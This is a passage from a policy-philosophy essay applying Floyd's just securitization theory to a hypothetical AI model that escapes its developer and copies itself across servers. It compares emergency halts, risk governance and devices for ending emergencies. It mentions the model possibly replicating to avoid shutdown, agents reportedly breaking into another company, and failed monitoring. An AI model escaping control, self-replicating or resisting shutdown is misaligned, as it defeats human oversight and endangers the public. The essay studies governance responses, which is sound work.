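The order to disconnect servers does better on the last criterion than the order to stop training at other companies, because disconnection acts directly on the escaped copies and the halt does nothing about them. To justify the halt, the prime minister would need separate evidence that other companies' models were likely to escape too, perhaps because the companies all relied on the same faulty monitoring. Without that evidence, the halt would look like a policy that somebody had already wanted before the escape.

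The government should also consider milder measures. Hosting companies might cooperate voluntarily, and a judge might sign orders within hours. OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026 without emergency powers, though only after they had broken into another company. The escaped model in this example is harder to stop because it is no longer on its developer's computers.

### When a government must act

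Floyd has since argued that securitization can be a duty. In the chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, she says a government may use emergency measures when it expects them to work best, but this becomes a duty only after ordinary measures have failed. Trying milder measures first gives better evidence of whether they work than predicting their results. It may also shrink the problem, which matters because a government can handle only so many emergencies at once. She makes an exception when there is no time to try them, as when ballistic missiles are already on their way.

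A government must try ordinary measures for long enough to see whether they work, but not so long that people are put in danger. Floyd thinks it could tell within days or weeks whether new infections were falling in an outbreak of dengue fever, but might need 18 months or more to judge measures against climate change.

Officials could count the running copies of the escaped model, but the number could grow quickly while they waited. If it doubled every 12 hours, a two-day trial of voluntary cooperation would leave 16 times as many copies to find. Unless the government had strong reason to think milder measures would work, this case would resemble the missile case more than the dengue case.

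The philosopher Kieran Oberman's work on war suggests an objection to Floyd's distinction. If emergency action is the best way to save people, and the burden is reasonable, it is hard to see how a government could be free not to take it. Floyd replies that some good acts go beyond duty, and that there is value in leaving the choice open. This reply is more convincing when a government is deciding whether to risk its own soldiers' lives to rescue foreigners than when it is protecting its own citizens, who presumably expect it to choose whatever would protect them best.

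### Judging a threat nobody understands

A deeper objection is that nobody can judge threats as well as the theory requires. Rataj makes this case about hostile states in a master's thesis, *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* (2022). Floyd proposes to infer an adversary's intentions by comparing its words with its actions, and then to assess its capabilities. But a frightened state and an aggressive one may both buy missiles, and states that only want to be safe can alarm each other into an arms race, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Outsiders also struggle to measure military strength, let alone morale. Rataj asks how much certainty is enough and who decides.

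With AI, intentions are even harder to read. The escaped model might be copying itself to finish a task someone gave it or to stop anyone from switching it off, and the server logs could look the same in both cases. Floyd sorts threats into those that people intend, those they cause unintentionally, and those with no human origin. The escape began as the second kind, through the company's neglect. But if the model now has aims of its own, it behaves more like an enemy, and Floyd did not design her theory to assess the intentions of software.

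Capabilities are easier to test, but experts still disagree about them. In June 2026, the government and Anthropic could not agree on what a single jailbreak allowed one model to do.

Floyd answers that all planning relies on incomplete evidence, as when governments build infrastructure for populations they can only forecast. When people disagree about whether ordinary measures have failed, she wants the government to set out the reasons on both sides in public, as a reasonable person would weigh them, and to keep records of past cases as precedents. This is sensible, but population forecasts draw on decades of data, and there are no such records for escaped superintelligent systems. For AI, the theory is more useful for listing the questions a government should have to answer than for finding the right answers.

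Officials may not have time to consider the questions either. Loader argues that emergencies discourage this kind of reflection, and that officials often deny they are doing anything exceptional. Floyd replies that in Britain about two weeks passed between the first advice to stay at home with Covid-19 symptoms and the legal lockdown. But in June 2026 the American government took about a day to act against Anthropic's models. To apply Floyd's criteria in an AI emergency, a government would need to do much of the work beforehand, for example by deciding which test results would count as evidence of a threat to survival.

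### Governing a risk

Riskification offers a way to avoid the emergency altogether. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that riskification is a separate process, not a weaker form of securitization. Security politics usually deals with direct causes of harm, while risk politics deals with the conditions that make harm possible. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, discuss the practical implications.

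| | Fighting a threat | Governing a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Defend against a particular danger | Make harm less likely and society less vulnerable |
| Time | Urgent, for as long as the danger lasts | Long-term, often permanent |
| Institutions | Emergency powers and exceptional measures | Routine monitoring, precaution and preparation |
| Escaped model | Find the copies and shut them down | Secure the weights, check who rents servers, rehearse a shutdown |

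Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also favour risk management for AI, but it may be too slow for a crisis. Morsut and Engen would presumably disagree. They count Covid-19 lockdowns as riskification because governments explained them openly and people generally accepted them as legitimate. Floyd treats the same lockdowns as securitization. If closing a country within days counts as risk management, then risk management can be fast, but the difference in time that Corry describes between it and securitization mostly disappears.

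A better reply is that ordinary law can work quickly if somebody has written it in advance. A fire inspector can close a nightclub in an evening without declaring an emergency. The law could let an AI regulator order a shutdown within the hour and have a judge review the order within a week. The prime minister in the example would then have little need for emergency powers over data centres. But preparation fails if nobody uses it, as happened with OpenAI's monitoring system before the July break-in.

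Risk management also has dangers. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Knudsen compare an American system for detecting intrusions into government networks with parts of Britain's Prevent programme against terrorism, and describe how calculating and profiling risk can produce "subjects of insecurity", or people whom the system marks as potential dangers. Checks on who rents computing power could mark security researchers this way, because their legitimate work often looks like an attack. Such checks also have no natural end, because the risk never quite goes away.

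### How one technology left security politics

Under Floyd's theory, a government must end an emergency as soon as it has dealt with the threat, or immediately if the emergency was never justified. Ideally, it should announce the end publicly and drop the security language along with the measures. It should also repair the damage, so that the emergency does not start again.

The American government's treatment of encryption shows how this can happen with software. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it was legally similar to exporting weapons. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose free encryption program had spread abroad, before dropping the case in January 1996. The government's worry was reasonable, since the NSA's work would be harder if foreign armies and criminals could use strong encryption.

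Congress had asked the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, to study encryption policy. Thirteen of the study committee's 16 members received security clearances and secret briefings. In May 1996 the committee reported that people could debate the policy reasonably without the secret information, and recommended looser controls. That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export most retail products after a single review.

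The inquiry was only one of several causes. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, online shopping needed it, and American software companies were losing business. The argument also continued. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and the two sides argued in public. The disagreement remained, but the government had to make its case like anyone else, which is roughly what desecuritization is meant to achieve.

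### Devices for ending an emergency

An *expiry date* makes a measure lapse unless somebody renews it. Congress gave 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions such a date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The NSA came to rely on one of the other two to collect telephone records. The expiry date forced Congress to decide whether to keep that provision, but Congress kept renewing it until Snowden revealed how the NSA was using it. His leak changed the outcome, and the provision lapsed on 1 June 2015, a day before Congress voted to end bulk collection.

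This is why *legislative review* needs *declassification* to work. A parliament that cannot see the evidence will usually extend an emergency, because its members do not want to be responsible for the next attack. Governments cannot publish everything, but they could promise to release the evidence for an AI emergency by a fixed date, after engineers have repaired the weaknesses it reveals. *Independent inquiry* can examine some of what must stay secret. The encryption committee told the public that the classified information did not settle the argument, which people without clearances could not have known.

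None of these devices is reliable once an organization depends on the emergency. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar who took part in Floyd's symposium, describes how the UN Security Council responded to the attacks of September 2001. Within 17 days, it had ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Later resolutions required passenger records and biometric databases. The UN also created committees and offices with time-limited mandates, which member states have always renewed.

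De Londras doubts that "extraordinary" is the right word for measures that were meant to last, and Floyd concedes that her theory of exceptional measures doesn't cover them. The case supports Leicht's warning that defence control of AI would be hard to reverse. Floyd thinks ending it would be difficult but not impossible. One way would be to turn the same institutions towards another real threat, though she questions whether that would be morally right.

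### Ending a halt and ending a secret programme

An emergency halt on AI training would probably be easier to end than a secret AI programme. Companies would lose money every day and would say so. Customers would complain about missing products, and investors would hire lobbyists. Few people other than inspectors would depend on the halt for their income. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June lasted less than three weeks.

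The people who benefit from a secret programme know about it, but most of the people who pay for it do not. Contractors and officials can defend its budget in private, and evidence that the original danger was false may stay secret, as it did with the missile gap.

But a halt has no natural end. Police might find the last running copy of an escaped model without knowing whether somebody had saved the weights on a disk. Researchers might never prove that the next model was safe. Officials would be blamed if they allowed training to resume and another model escaped, but not for waiting another month. And if chip factories kept running during the halt, the first training run afterwards could be much larger than any before it, giving cautious officials another reason to wait.

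An international halt might have the opposite problem of ending too easily. If one country resumed training, or its rivals suspected that it had, the others would have little reason to maintain the halt.

A government could reduce both dangers by deciding at the start what would end the halt. It might require an independent report on how the model escaped and 60 days with no copy detected, and let the order lapse after 90 days unless parliament voted to renew it. But with a deadline, companies could lobby parliament to let a necessary halt expire.

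A halt to AI training that exempted government laboratories would be the hardest arrangement to end. Companies would press for permission to resume training, but once they had it, few people outside the government would have both the knowledge and a reason to ask what the laboratories had built during the halt.
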